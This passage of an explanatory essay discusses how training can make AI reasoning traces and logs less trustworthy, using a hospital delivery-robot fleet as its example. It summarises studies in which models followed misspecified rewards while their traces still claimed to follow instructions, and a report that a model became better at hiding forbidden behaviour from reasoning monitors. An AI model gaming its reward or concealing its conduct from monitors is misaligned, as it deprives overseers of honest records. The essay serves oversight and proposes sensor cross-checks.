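Training on this score favours the false entry, even if nobody intended that and the robot has no wish to deceive. A symbolic planner with fixed logging code is safer because it cannot choose what to write. But if training also adjusts the people detector, the detector may learn to overestimate distances, which the fixed code will then record.

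Leaving the log out of the score does not remove the risk if the score itself is flawed. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three language models on three tasks with rewards that contradicted the instructions. In one task, the instructions set a word limit but the reward favoured answers that exceeded it. The models learned to write answers up to three times too long, while their reasoning traces mostly still discussed how to stay within the limit. Across all three tasks, a monitor that read the traces flagged only 18% of the cases in which a model had followed the reward instead of its instructions. Similarly, a robot rewarded only for speed might keep writing in its log about giving patients space while passing closer and closer to them.

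Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy in which a language model looked at samples of behaviour with their rewards, worked out what the reward really favoured, and added that description to the task during training. The real goal then appeared in the traces more often, and the monitor's score rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

Another approach is to reward a model for disclosing what influenced its answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes training in which the prompt contains something that can influence the answer, such as a hint. A model gains four points if it follows the hint and says so in its trace, loses two if it follows the hint silently or cites it without following it, and gets zero if it does neither. This discourages following hints silently, but a model that follows a hint openly scores higher than one that ignores it, so the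 training may also make models easier to sway. A hospital that copied the scheme directly would reward a robot more for squeezing past a patient and admitting it than for waiting.

Companies can also train on a record by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning traces to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two other models. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* gives a later figure of 5.1% for Mythos Preview, and 0.2% to 2.7% for other models. It also reports that Mythos Preview was noticeably better at hiding forbidden behaviour from monitors that could read its reasoning. This fits the worry about training pressure, but it does not prove that the error was the cause, because Mythos Preview may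 have differed from the other models in other ways.

For the hospital fleet, the safest course is to keep log entries and reviewers' verdicts out of the training score and to measure distances with the ceiling sensors. The company also has to be careful when choosing between finished versions, because if it tests twenty and picks the one with the fewest alerts, it may pick the one whose entries look best.

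The ceiling sensors can also test for this. Before an update, the gaps in the log might differ from the sensors' measurements by 2 centimetres on average. If, after the update, the robots log gaps 15 centimetres wider than the sensors measure, mission control should withdraw the update, even if every entry looks reasonable.
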